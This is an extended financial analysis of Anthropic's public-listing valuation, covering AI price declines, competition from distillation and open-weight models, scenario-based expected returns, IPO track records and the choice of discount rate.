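Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, the cost of answering a question on a test of PhD-level science at 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

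At 13-fold a year, a price falls by about 72% in six months. Amodei's example shows why that matters. He argues that AI companies' losses hide profitable models: one that costs $1 billion to train brings in $2 billion the next year, while the company is already spending $10 billion on its successor. If a rival matches the model after six months and the price falls at Epoch AI's rate, the second half-year brings in only $0.28 billion instead of $1 billion, unless usage grows. The total of $1.28 billion barely covers the training, before any cost of running the model. Menlo estimates that businesses now spend $1.70 on using AI for every dollar that goes into developing models, which is already below Amodei's two-to-one. (It leaves out consumers' spending.)

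Usage grows when prices fall. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft to estimate how demand for models responds to price. It finds a short-run elasticity just above one, which means that a 10% price cut raises usage by a little more than 10%. Ramp's October figures fit this estimate. The average price of a token fell by 21% in a month and spending on AI rose by 1.65%, so businesses must have used nearly 30% more tokens. This is only a rough check, because part of the fall in price came from customers moving to cheaper models, and some of the growth would have happened anyway.

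When the elasticity of demand is one, a price cut leaves revenue unchanged but lowers profit, because the developer pays for computing on every extra token. Suppose a company sells $100 of tokens that cost $50 to produce, and cuts its price by 10%. With an elasticity of 1.1, usage rises by about 12% and revenue by 1%, to $101. Computing costs rise to $56, so profit falls from $50 to $45. Profit would rise only if the cost per token fell too. Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Its total revenue still rose by more than $5 billion, mostly because customers gave its models more work.

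In *The moat is moot* (2026), Nicolas accepts that any single model soon becomes a commodity but thinks a developer can profit by always having the next one. Customers' behaviour supports this up to a point. On Ramp, the most capable models accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than the month before. In July, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), the list price of a million output tokens ranged from $4.25 for a Meta model to $50 for Claude Mythos 5, and customers bought both.

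PitchBook argues that buyers pay for reliability. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, an expensive one costs $3 and succeeds 95% of the time, and checking each attempt takes $10 of an employee's time. A finished task then costs $22 with the cheap model and under $14 with the expensive one. The expensive model loses this advantage if the cheap one becomes almost as reliable, or if software can do the checking.

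Prices are falling even at the top of the market. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.8 in July and charges $20 for Opus 5.5. The company also says in its prospectus that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Customers get a better product for less money, which helps Anthropic only if they spend the savings on using it more.

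### Copying the leader

A rival can copy a good model without knowing how its developer built it. In a process called distillation, the rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This costs far less than building the original, because the answers contain much of what the developer paid to discover. Distillation helps a rival stay close behind the leader, but isn't enough on its own to overtake it.

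A developer can ban accounts that appear to be copying its model, but it then loses the revenue from them. Fried reported that 5–7% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who broke its rules, which amounts to roughly $2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that came from distillation.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pass such gains on to everyone. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. In Menlo's survey, open models' share of the tokens that American businesses use rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. The average open model costs $0.13 per million tokens, and the average closed one about $0.70. Chinese models accounted for 89% of the spending on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone accounted for 61%.

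Open-weight models have only a 4% share, but Patience argues that they don't have to win market share to limit what other developers can charge, since a customer can always threaten to use one. That is hard to prove, because such threats don't show up in sales figures. But Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". The coding tool Cursor, once one of the largest buyers of Claude, built its own model on an open one from Moonshot. American firms now host Moonshot's Kimi models on American servers without storing customers' data, which removes one common objection to Chinese models.

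The limit is strongest for routine work. Customer service produced 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8% in June, and Kharazian expects customer service teams to prefer cheap, fast models. If most future growth comes from such work, the developers of the best models will get a smaller share of it than they got of the growth in programming.

### Rivals that can afford to sell AI cheaply

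Google, Meta and Amazon earn their profits from other products, so they can give AI away or bundle it with something else. Google puts Gemini into its search engine, office software and phones. Pejic thinks Menlo's 9% understates Google's position because much of its AI revenue from businesses comes as part of a larger bill. A business that already pays for Google's office software may find the assistant included with it good enough and never compare it with Claude.

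Meta released a closed model in October, and three days later published the weights of another that runs on two desktop computers. According to Patience, Meta makes no direct money from either. Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic, released its own open model in early December. These companies would rather have cheap AI everywhere than see one developer collect the profit from it. They may not keep AI cheap, though, because their shareholders also want a return, and a company that has driven out its rivals can raise its prices again.

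SpaceX's xAI business is a newer threat. In October, 6.3% of Ramp's business customers paid for its products, up from 4.1% a month earlier. Kharazian expects a three-way race that pushes down OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices.

Axios wrote in June that AI was unlikely to be a winner-take-all market and that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting. Evidence since then suggests the market will be an oligopoly of three to five companies with a changing leader. An oligopoly can be very profitable, as cloud computing has been for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But it is most profitable when customers find it hard to switch suppliers, which is the condition AI developers have the most trouble meeting.

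### Who keeps the profit

Even a developer that beats its rivals has to share the gains with its suppliers and customers. The largest profits generally go to whoever controls the scarcest resource, which in 2026 has been computing capacity.

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Sacra, or 58% of its revenue, up from 48% the quarter before. Anthropic attributed its weaker margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term capacity rented at higher prices. So when demand for Claude grew faster than Anthropic had planned, part of the gain went to the owners of the chips.

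Chipmakers may earn the largest share of the profits. If half of Anthropic's compute spending goes to chips, and the chipmakers earn Nvidia's 56% margin, they make about $16 of profit on every $100 of Claude sales, while Anthropic makes an operating loss of $3. The 50% figure is a guess, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic because its compute spending includes training models that will earn money later. Chip profits also attract competitors, and Google and Amazon already use their own chips.

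Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing capacity to Anthropic and take a fee on the nearly half of its sales that go through their cloud marketplaces. They also decide how to present Claude next to competing models, including their own. Because Anthropic sells through all three, no single one can cut it off from the market.

Model developers are gaining ground against the companies that build products on top of models. In December 2025, Menlo Ventures found that more than half of business spending on AI went to applications. Its 2026 report put that share at 44%, including some applications made by the developers themselves. Sales of the developers' own coding tools rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, out of a coding market of $34 billion. As a result, customers like Spellbook start to see their supplier as a competitor.

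Customers may end up with most of the value AI creates. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the benefit from new technology in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He inferred this from how much higher productivity led to higher profits rather than lower prices. In his model, innovators start with about 7% of the benefit, and their share shrinks by about 20% a year as others copy them. At a discount rate of around 9%, they keep 7% × 9 ÷ (9 + 20), or 2.2%.

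Anthropic's listing price requires a yearly profit of about $278 billion in 2036. If that profit were 7% of the value Anthropic's models created that year, they would have to create about $4 trillion of value. At 2.2%, they would have to create $12.6 trillion. The 7% is a better comparison for a company still at the height of its success, because the 2.2% covers all the future benefits of an innovation, including those that arrive decades after the innovator's profit has gone.

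Nordhaus's estimate is also an average over a whole economy, in which most innovations had little protection from copying. Some companies have kept a far larger share of the value they created, and his data end before Google and Meta became large. Because he counted innovators as a single group, we can't tell from his estimate how Nvidia and Anthropic would split the profit.

Nordhaus's 7% is close to what the optimists already assume. In 陆's example, AI saves a customer $40 and the model's developer gets at most $10 of it. With a 30% margin, that is at most $3 of profit, or 7.5% of the saving. The disagreement is about the 20% annual decline. Nordhaus chose that rate by judgement rather than measuring it directly, but it matches the average decline that Mauboussin and Callahan report. A decline that fast would roughly quadruple the revenue that Anthropic's listing price requires.

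## From scenarios to an expected return

An estimate such as $0.93 trillion of revenue in 2036 is only one possible outcome. Anthropic's revenue could be far lower or far higher, and both are easy to imagine because the lead in AI keeps changing. A buyer therefore needs to consider several outcomes, with a value and a probability for each.

FutureSearch published a short-range forecast of this kind just before Anthropic's listing. Counting only basic shares, it gave a 10% chance that the company would be worth less than $800 billion after 90 days, a 50% chance of less than $1.16 trillion, and a 10% chance of more than $1.7 trillion. Forecasts for 2036 have to be much cruder, but three outcomes are enough to show the arithmetic.

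### Three outcomes for one company

Suppose investors pay $1.5 trillion for a company, which was Anthropic's fully diluted value at its listing. To return 10% a year, the company has to be worth $3.9 trillion on average in ten years. In this example, a company that wins the market is worth $15 trillion by then, one that merely survives is still worth $1.5 trillion, and one that fails is worth nothing. The chance of surviving without winning is 50%. The chance of winning then has to be

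(3.89 − 0.5 × 1.5) ÷ 15 = 21%

| Outcome in ten years | Value | Probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | $15 trillion | 21% | $3.14 trillion |
| Survives | $1.5 trillion | 50% | $0.75 trillion |
| Fails | Nothing | 29% | Nothing |

Winning contributes 81% of the average. The assumption about survival matters much less. If the chance of surviving were 30%, the required chance of winning would rise only to 23%.

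The average return is 10% a year, but the median return is zero. The median is the middle outcome, with half the probability on either side. Here that is the survival scenario, in which the buyer gets her $1.5 trillion back after ten years. In 79% of cases she does no better than that.

The chance of winning changes the average return a great deal and the median not at all:

| Chance of winning | Average return at $1.5 trillion | Average return at $2.2 trillion |
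|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% a year | –3.8% a year |
| 10% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 9.6% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| 40% | 16.2% | 11.9% |

The median return is zero in every row of the first column. In the second column, which uses Anthropic's price on 3 December, it is –3.8% a year in every row. At that price, Anthropic needs a 33% chance of winning for the expected return to be 10% a year.

A $15 trillion winner would be worth more than three times what Alphabet was worth in June. At a terminal multiple of 14, it would earn about $1.1 trillion a year after tax. Bulls don't find this absurd. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he could hardly imagine the industry not having trillions of dollars of revenue before 2030. If the winner is worth only $10 trillion, as bears might assume, the chance of winning required at the listing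 price rises to 31%.

A valuation based on one forecast can leave out the possibility that the company fails. Damodaran's spreadsheet sets the probability of failure to zero unless the user changes it, and Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, point out that he left it at zero in both of his SpaceX valuations this year. Some analysts instead allow for failure by using a higher discount rate. In the example, a 29% chance of failure over ten years adds 3.8 percentage points to the annual rate, so an analyst who forecasts only the outcomes in which the company survives should discount at 13.8%. An analyst who uses this higher rate and also assigns a probability to failure counts the risk twice.

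### Adding up the chances of winning

If only one company can win, the contenders' chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%. So although a 21% chance may seem reasonable for Anthropic on its own, we can check whether the contenders' prices are consistent with each other by adding up the chances they imply.

The table applies the same three outcomes to four companies. The values for Google's AI business and xAI are guesses, because neither has a share price of its own.

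| Company | Value today | Chance of winning needed if the prize is $15 trillion | If the prize is $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (3 December) | $2.2 trillion | 33% | 50% |
| Google's AI business (guess) | $1.5 trillion | 21% | 31% |
| OpenAI (March) | $0.85 trillion | 10% | 15% |
| xAI (guess) | $0.5 trillion | 4% | 5% |
| Total, before rounding | $5.05 trillion | 67% | 101% |

The prices pass the test if the prize is $15 trillion, which leaves a third of the probability for Meta, the Chinese developers, and the possibility that nobody wins. They fail it if the prize is $10 trillion. Anthropic's price also becomes implausible at that size, because a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of surviving without winning add up to 100%, leaving no chance of failure.

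The test works only if every company's shares are counted the same way. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter, valued Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in late November. The Anthropic figure appears to use basic shares, and the OpenAI figure is the valuation the company hopes to get from private investors. If OpenAI gets it, the totals in the table rise to 74% and 111%.

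An investor who buys all four companies pays $5.05 trillion. If the prize is $15 trillion and the chances are right, her average return is 10% a year, the same as from any one of them. Her median return is at least 11.5% a year, because in two thirds of cases she owns the winner, which alone would return that much on everything she paid. If she owned only Anthropic, she would most likely lose money.

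Owning all four does not protect her against a smaller prize. If the prize is $7.5 trillion, her average return falls to just under 5% a year. She also loses if the winner is a company she doesn't own, or if competition leaves no winner.

An oligopoly seems more likely than a single winner. Because several companies could win, their chances of winning could add up to more than 100%, but each winner would be worth less. Amodei told Patel that he expects a small number of developers to reach a Cournot equilibrium, in which each firm decides how much to produce and prices stay above cost. In the textbook version, with three identical firms and demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises, the three together earn 75% of what a monopolist would, or 25% each. If a monopoly is worth $15 trillion, each of the three is worth $3.75 trillion.

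Even if Anthropic were certain to be one of the three, a buyer would then earn 9.6% a year at its listing price and 5.5% at the December price. Amodei argues that models differ, which would let their developers earn more than the textbook allows. His argument supports the claim that AI companies can be profitable, but the price requires a much stronger claim.

### Growth that arrives late

In most industries, a company whose sales grow more slowly than expected is worth less but survives. An AI company may fail, because it has to order computing capacity one or two years before it knows how much it can sell.

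Amodei gave Patel an example. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. If revenue then came to $800 billion, he said, "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion, against a compute bill of $1 trillion.

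In this remark, Amodei was describing an order he had decided not to place. He said Anthropic had bought enough for strong growth but not for another tenfold year, and that things would have to go quite badly before it was in financial trouble. People often repeat the remark in a stronger form. Economics Online's *Real Options Theory*, for instance, presents it as a warning that Anthropic would go bankrupt if its AI development were delayed by a year.

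A rough calculation supports him, although Anthropic has signed many more contracts since then. Its compute commitments average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030. Suppose its growth runs a year late and its 2028 revenue is about $100 billion instead of the $195 billion it projects. If its other costs stay at the third quarter's pace of about $31 billion a year, it would lose $48 billion that year. According to FutureSearch, Anthropic has about $213 billion of cash, including the money from its listing. It could therefore survive one such year, but four or five in a row would use up the cash.

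Parekh puts OpenAI's compute commitments at $750 billion and its run-rate revenue at about $70 billion, a ratio of about 11, which is nearly the same as Anthropic's. The ratio would be 15 using the lower run rate of $50 billion reported for the end of November. OpenAI has less room for error than Anthropic because it is losing far more money. If it kept losing money at the rate of its latest quarterly operating loss, it would use up the $130 billion on its balance sheet in about two and a half years.

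A company in this position can usually sell more shares, but its existing shareholders then get a smaller part of any later success. If a company worth $300 billion after a slump, before the sale, raises $100 billion, the new investors get a quarter of it. Pejic describes OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of shares at a lower price than in the previous sale. The company gives up more of itself for each dollar it raises, and staff learn that their shares have lost value.

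A company can dilute its owners even if it never has a slump. If the $1.5 trillion company has to raise $300 billion at its current valuation to reach the same outcomes, the new investors will own a sixth of it. If staff awards also add 1% a year to the share count, today's shares end up as about 75% of the company, worth $11.3 trillion in a $15 trillion win. The chance of winning needed to justify the price then rises from 21% to 29%.

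Economics Online argues that investors should value AI companies as collections of options, because a company can fund an unproven product in small steps and stop if nobody wants it. Uncertainty makes an option more valuable because its holder can abandon it if things go badly. This argument is a fair criticism of a single forecast, but it is less of a problem for a list of scenarios, which already includes failures in which shareholders lose no more than they paid. The option argument also depends on a company being able to stop spending, and most of Anthropic's compute commitments are firm.

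### Whether a winner could collect

In the example, a company that won the AI market would make an after-tax profit of about $1.1 trillion a year. Governments or the company's own board might not leave all of it to shareholders.

The simplest threat is a tax increase. The US federal tax rate on corporate profits is 21%, down from 35% before 2018. A return to 35% would cut the winner's after-tax profit by 18% and raise the required chance of winning from 21% to 25%. If a government took half of the winner's profit, through a special tax, price controls or a large shareholding, the required chance would be 42%. Public ownership is plausible even in the United States, where the federal government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

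These risks are worse for the share price than their overall probability suggests, because they are concentrated in the outcome that contributes most to that price. A government is much more likely to impose a special tax on an AI company that earns $1 trillion a year and does the work of millions of people than on one that barely survives. A forced break-up might be less harmful, since shareholders would own the pieces, but competing pieces would earn less than a monopoly.

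A winner might also choose to give some of the profit away. Amodei told Patel that AI that cures diseases would bring enormous benefits to patients, and that he cares greatly about everyone having access to it. He said it's an open question how much of the money would go to the AI company rather than to drug companies. As public benefit corporations, Anthropic and OpenAI can put their stated purposes ahead of some profit, and ordinary shareholders can't outvote the people in control. The need to raise money for the next model strongly limits how much a board can give away while companies are still competing to win, but a company that has already won may not need new investors.

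When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that was to go to the non-profit that controlled it. It also told investors to think of their money almost as a donation, because nobody could know what money would be for once AI surpassed people at most work. OpenAI dropped the cap when it reorganised in 2025. Such a cap would hardly matter to somebody who buys at today's prices, since even the $15 trillion win would return only ten times their money.

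OpenAI's warning about money still applies here. If AI made most goods very cheap, or if governments shared out the gains, an extra dollar would benefit its owner less in the scenario where the company wins than it does today. A buyer who expects this should count the $15 trillion at less than its face value. If she counts it at half, she needs the company to have a 42% chance of winning, the same as if a government had taken half the profit.

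### The record of lopsided bets

Over the past century, most American shares have done poorly and a few have made very large gains. *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) measured the returns on 29,754 shares from 1926 to 2025. The average return over a share's life was more than 30,000%, and the median was –6.9%. All of the $91 trillion that shareholders gained beyond the return on Treasury bills came from 3.7% of companies, and half came from 46 companies. The other 96.3% together did no better than Treasury bills.

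Part of this lopsidedness comes from compounding. A share that each year either rises by 70% or falls by 50%, with equal chances, has an average return of 10% a year, so after ten years it is worth 2.6 times its starting price on average. But the most likely result is five good years and five bad ones, which leaves the owner with 44% of what she paid. The average is higher because a share can't lose more than 100%, while its gains have no fixed limit, so a few very large gains pull it up.

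The example's median return of zero is therefore ordinary. Bessembinder found that in the four most recent decades the median share returned about 5.8% over a decade, and that fewer than half of shares beat Treasury bills. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?* summarises his study of more than 64,000 shares worldwide from 1991 to 2020, in which 55% of American shares and 57% of shares elsewhere did worse than Treasury bills.

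Despite these figures, shares have not been a bad purchase on average, because gains on the rare winners have offset losses on the others. But the case for buying any one share depends on the chance that it will be among the winners. The record of newly listed companies gives some evidence of how well buyers estimate that chance.

Jay Ritter, an economist at the University of Florida, has compared the returns on new listings with those of the whole market since 1980. Currency's *Mind the expectation gap* (2026) reports that of 4,110 listings by companies with substantial sales, only 14 were priced at more than 40 times their yearly sales. Twelve of the 14 did worse than the market over the next three years, and the 14 as a whole trailed it by an average of 15.4 percentage points.

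Fourteen companies is a small sample, but the result probably isn't just bad luck. If each had a 60% chance of trailing the market, which is a guess at what is normal, there would be only about a 4% chance of 12 or more doing so. But many of the 14 probably listed in 1999 and 2000, and if so, the result mostly reflects the end of one boom. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter 2026) shows that the median technology company listed at 27 times sales in 1999 and 32 times in 2000.

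Carson Group's *The Summer of Mega-IPOs* gives a much worse figure from Ritter's data, with shares above 40 times sales trailing the market by 58.5 percentage points. Those shares rose by 94% on their first day, compared with 35% for the 14 companies. Carson Group seems to have sorted companies by their price at the end of the first day, which would add many that passed 40 times sales only after trading began. The record for investors who buy at the listing price is different from the record for those who buy that afternoon.

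Anthropic is close to the cutoff. Using Ritter's method, which takes the basic share count and the past year's sales, its price was about 31 times sales at its listing, 37 times at the end of the first day and 45 times on 3 December. Using the fully diluted share count, it was 43 times sales at the listing. SpaceX listed at more than 90 times sales, higher than any of the 14.

Ritter's data also contain the bulls' best evidence. Companies with venture capital backing and more than $100 million of sales beat the market by 12 percentage points over three years, even for investors who bought at the end of the first day. Large technology companies that were losing money when they listed beat it by 11 points, excluding listings from 1999 and 2000. Anthropic fits both groups. The second result is less reassuring, because anyone who relies on it has to assume that the present technology boom will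 end differently from the last great one, which it leaves out.

There are only a handful of cases for the very largest companies. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*, looked at the six biggest technology listings from Facebook's in 2012 onwards. Five of them were below their first-day closing price six months later, and three lost more than half their value within a year. Facebook was one of the five, and it later became one of the most valuable companies in the world, so six months is too short to judge a ten-year investment.

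Economists have also tested whether investors overpay for shares that resemble lottery tickets. *Maxing Out* (2011), by Turan Bali, Nusret Cakici and Robert Whitelaw, sorted American shares each month by their largest one-day gain in the previous month. The tenth with the largest gains went on to earn over one percentage point a month less than the tenth with the smallest. *Expected Idiosyncratic Skewness* (2010), by Brian Boyer, Todd Mitton and Keith Vorkink, found a gap of about the same size when it sorted shares by how lopsided their future returns were likely to be.

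The usual explanation is that some people enjoy a small chance of a huge gain and will accept a poor average return to get it. In the example, a buyer who pays $1.5 trillion for a company with a 10% chance of winning earns 4% a year on average instead of 10%. It's doubtful how far this applies to Anthropic, because the shares with the biggest jumps in these studies tend to be small and hard to trade, while large professional investors study Anthropic closely. Its price could still reflect the same preference, since the company is well known and many people, including staff and customers, would like to own part of it.

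### The venture investor's reply

Venture investors accept that most of their companies will disappoint because they buy many companies, so they earn close to the average return, and one success can pay for all the failures. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Fortune reported that the firm Sound Ventures had turned $435 million into a stake worth $7 billion. A return of 16 times the original investment would cover the total loss of 15 others of the same size.

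A few large gains can also raise the average return on newly listed shares. The Miami Herald describes a list of 152 listings with an average return of 388%, even though 62 of them were not above their listing price and several were total losses. Shopify and Palo Alto Networks account for almost a third of that average. The 388% is not measured against the market, but a Reuters analysis in Daily Sabah compared a different set of popular listings with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The listings gained 27% on average, against 53% for the index over the same periods.

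The reply is right that a median return of zero is no reason to reject a price of $1.5 trillion. But its argument depends on making many separate bets at low prices. A buyer at Anthropic's listing price gets ten times her money if the company wins. If the losers end up worthless, she needs one winner for every ten such bets to get her money back, and more than one in four to earn 10% a year. There aren't ten frontier AI companies to buy, and the ones that exist could all disappoint together if customers spend less on AI than investors expect.

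The biggest successes have made large gains after listing, though the trader Dennis Dick told Reuters that it's hard to make money on such companies without buying before they list. Ritter points out in Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026) that Google was worth $28 billion at the end of its first day of trading in 2004 and is worth more than $4 trillion now, so nearly all of the gains came after the listing. That is a return of about 25% a year for 22 years, roughly what Anthropic would have to earn for ten years to reach $15 trillion. But Google started at about one-fiftieth of Anthropic's value. If Anthropic's value grew as many times over as Google's has, it would be worth more than $200 trillion, nearly twice what the world produces in a year.

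## What return investors should require for the risk

The $0.93 trillion of revenue and the 21% chance of winning that justify Anthropic's listing price are both based on a required return of 10% a year. The profits are so far in the future that a slightly different rate would change both numbers a lot. The right rate depends on the risk a buyer takes, but only part of that risk earns a higher return.

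### The risk that other holdings can't remove

Suppose 100 companies each bet everything on a separate coin toss, and either double in value or become worthless. An investor who puts all her money into one of them has an even chance of losing it. If she spreads it evenly over all 100, she will end up with 80% to 120% of her money about 95 times out of 100. She can therefore pay nearly the average value for each share, and she will outbid anyone who wants a higher return for the risk of a single toss. But if one toss decides the outcome for all 100 companies, spreading the money doesn't reduce the risk, and investors will hold the shares only for a higher average return.

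Investors can spread most of the risk of Anthropic losing to OpenAI, or the reverse, by owning both, since one company's loss is often the other's gain. The risk that customers never spend trillions on AI affects the whole industry, so owning several AI companies doesn't reduce it. Investors should therefore include Anthropic's chance of losing to a rival in their forecast of its profits, and raise the discount rate only for the risk it shares with the rest of the market.

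The usual measure of shared risk is beta, the percentage by which a share tends to move when the whole market moves by 1%. The required return is the return on a safe bond plus beta times the extra return investors want for holding shares in general (the equity premium). In mid-July 2026 the 30-year inflation-protected Treasury bond paid 3.05% a year above inflation, according to Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields* (2026). DoubleLine's *The Parallel Rise in Real and Nominal Yields* puts the long-term inflation rate implied by bond prices at about 2.2%, which brings the safe return to about 5.25% a year including inflation. If the equity premium is five points, a common assumption, a share with a beta of 1 should return about 10.25% a year, compared with 7.75% for a beta of 0.5 and 12.75% for a beta of 1.5.

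Discount rates of 8%, 10% and 13% therefore correspond roughly to betas of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The table shows the revenue Anthropic would need in 2036 at each rate, assuming a 30% margin.

| Discount rate | Listing price, terminal multiple fixed at 14 | Listing price, multiple changes with the rate | 3 December price, multiple changes with the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $0.77 trillion | $0.54 trillion | $0.79 trillion |
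| 10% | $0.93 trillion | $0.91 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 13% | $1.2 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

The multiple should fall as the rate rises because buyers in 2036 will discount profits too. If they expect profits to grow by 3% a year, they will pay 20 times profit at a rate of 8% but only 10 times at 13%. On that basis, going from 8% to 13% triples the required revenue. At the December price, a rate of 8% would require Anthropic to win 16% of a $5 trillion market, and a rate of 13% would require half of it. Anthropic may be a steadier business by 2036, in which case investors will require a lower return than they do now. The revenue needed to give today's buyer 13% would then be between the two listing-price figures, $1.2 trillion and $1.7 trillion.

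Anthropic's shares had traded for only about ten days by 3 December, which is too short a time to measure the company's beta. The choice of required return therefore has to rest on arguments about how AI companies will perform in good times and bad.

### Why AI shares might have to pay more

Companies that invest more in AI tend to have higher betas, according to research by Babina and co-authors cited in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026). A likely reason is that much of these companies' value depends on products they may build later, and investors quickly mark down that value when the economy weakens. Anthropic's compute commitments also raise its beta, because those costs stay the same when revenue falls.

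AI risk is also becoming harder to diversify away. In August, according to Gerut, Nvidia was worth more than $5 trillion, Alphabet $4.55 trillion and Microsoft $3.7 trillion. Anyone with an index fund is already heavily invested in AI, and buying Anthropic would add to that exposure. In Pástor and Veronesi's model of technology booms, investors can diversify away the risk of a new technology only until the whole economy adopts it.

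Some estimates of the required return are much higher than 13%. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) assumes that investment in AI infrastructure has to earn 15% a year above inflation, a figure from the fund manager Vanguard, which gives a range of 10% to 25%. Including inflation, that is about 17%. Justifying the listing price would then take $1.7 trillion of revenue, even at a multiple of 14. But a data centre full of chips that wear out in four years is probably riskier than Anthropic as a whole, since Anthropic can change suppliers.

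### Why buyers might accept less

People buy fire insurance although they lose money on it on average, because it pays out when they need money most. Chen argues in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) that AI shares can work the same way for people who may lose income to AI.

Chen's model contains a household that owns listed shares and also has income, mainly from work, that it can't insure. Each year there is a small chance of a sudden jump in AI. The jump raises consumption in the whole economy by half but halves the household's share of that consumption, leaving it a quarter poorer. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so their dividends more than triple. Given the risk aversion Chen assumes, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to the household after the jump as before.

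The household will therefore pay more for AI shares than for others. Chen reports these prices per dollar of yearly dividend:

| Yearly chance of a jump | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.5% | $15.50 | $11.10 |
| 1% | $26.50 | $13.30 |

The same equations show how much return investors give up for this insurance. If the chance of a jump is 1% a year, AI shares return 7.3% a year on average and other shares return 9.9%. AI shares earn 5.8% in a year without a jump and about 150% in the year of the jump. Their high price goes with a low expected return even though nobody in the model makes a mistake or expects to resell the shares to someone who will overpay.

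The effect on Anthropic's price could be large. A company that will be worth $3.9 trillion in ten years is worth $1.5 trillion now to a buyer who wants a 10% annual return. To a buyer who accepts 2.6 points less, the difference in Chen's example, it is worth $1.9 trillion.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) argues that if AI income goes to people in proportion to the wealth they hold when advanced AI arrives, they will accept a lower return on capital beforehand to get a larger share of that income.

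Chen's model is more convincing as a possibility than as an estimate. The pricing equation produces the prices in his table, but he chose the size of the jump and the household's loss for illustration. He supplied the outline and a set of tests, and AI agents wrote the model and most of the text. He also warns that one result, about when households would block AI development, is wrong as stated.

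The insurance may also fail to pay if the holder's company loses to a rival or a government takes the winner's profit. In Chen's model, taxing the owners of AI to support displaced households lowers the price of AI shares, because those households need less insurance. The price also falls if some of the jumps end in human extinction, because shares would then pay nothing. If a fifth of them do, the price falls from $26.50 to $20.50.

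The high price also depends on the household being unable to buy most AI wealth, which is in founders' stakes, private companies and companies that don't exist yet. If the household could buy those stakes, most of the difference between AI shares and other shares would disappear. Anthropic and SpaceX listed this year, which probably weakens the argument a little, although investors still can't buy shares in AI companies that haven't been founded.

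### Whether an AI boom makes shareholders richer or poorer

Wachter and Wachter use the same basic theory as Chen but reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, an AI boom makes everyone richer, so AI shares pay off when people already have plenty and an extra dollar matters least. Buyers therefore want a higher average return to hold them.

The disagreement is about how an AI boom would affect the people whose buying sets share prices. A software engineer with some savings might reasonably see Anthropic shares as insurance. But wealthy people own most shares and get much of their income from capital, so an AI boom would probably make them richer, which supports Wachter and Wachter's view. Chen's household may better describe the large pension funds, whose members live on wages.

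A share might also have both effects, falling more than the market in an ordinary recession and rising enormously in an AI boom that costs many people their jobs. A beta of 1.5 adds 2.5 points to the required return, and the insurance value in Chen's model subtracts 2.6 if such a boom has a 1% chance each year. Combining these numbers is crude because they come from different models, but it suggests that 10% is a sensible middle. A buyer who uses 8% is relying on the insurance argument, which a buyer who uses 13% rejects.

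### Two years of returns

AI shares should earn more than other shares on average if they are risky, and less if they act as insurance. Borri and colleagues used data from the OpenRouter marketplace and found that shares that rise when AI use grows have earned considerably higher returns than others.

*AI Premium* combines the weekly growth in tokens, spending and users across more than 400 models into one number, the AI factor. It measures how closely each American listed company's share price followed that factor over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for the movement of the whole market. It then sorts the companies into five groups of about 680 and tracks a portfolio that buys the most closely linked group and bets against the least closely linked one. The portfolio gained 0.60% a week in the revised version of September 2026, compared with 0.64% in an earlier version.

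A gain of 0.60% a week is about 37% a year, more than any plausible theory of risk could explain as a permanent reward. But the sample covers only 108 weeks, from March 2024 to March 2026, and the 95% range for the average is wide, from about 0.19% to 1.02% a week, or 10% to 69% a year.

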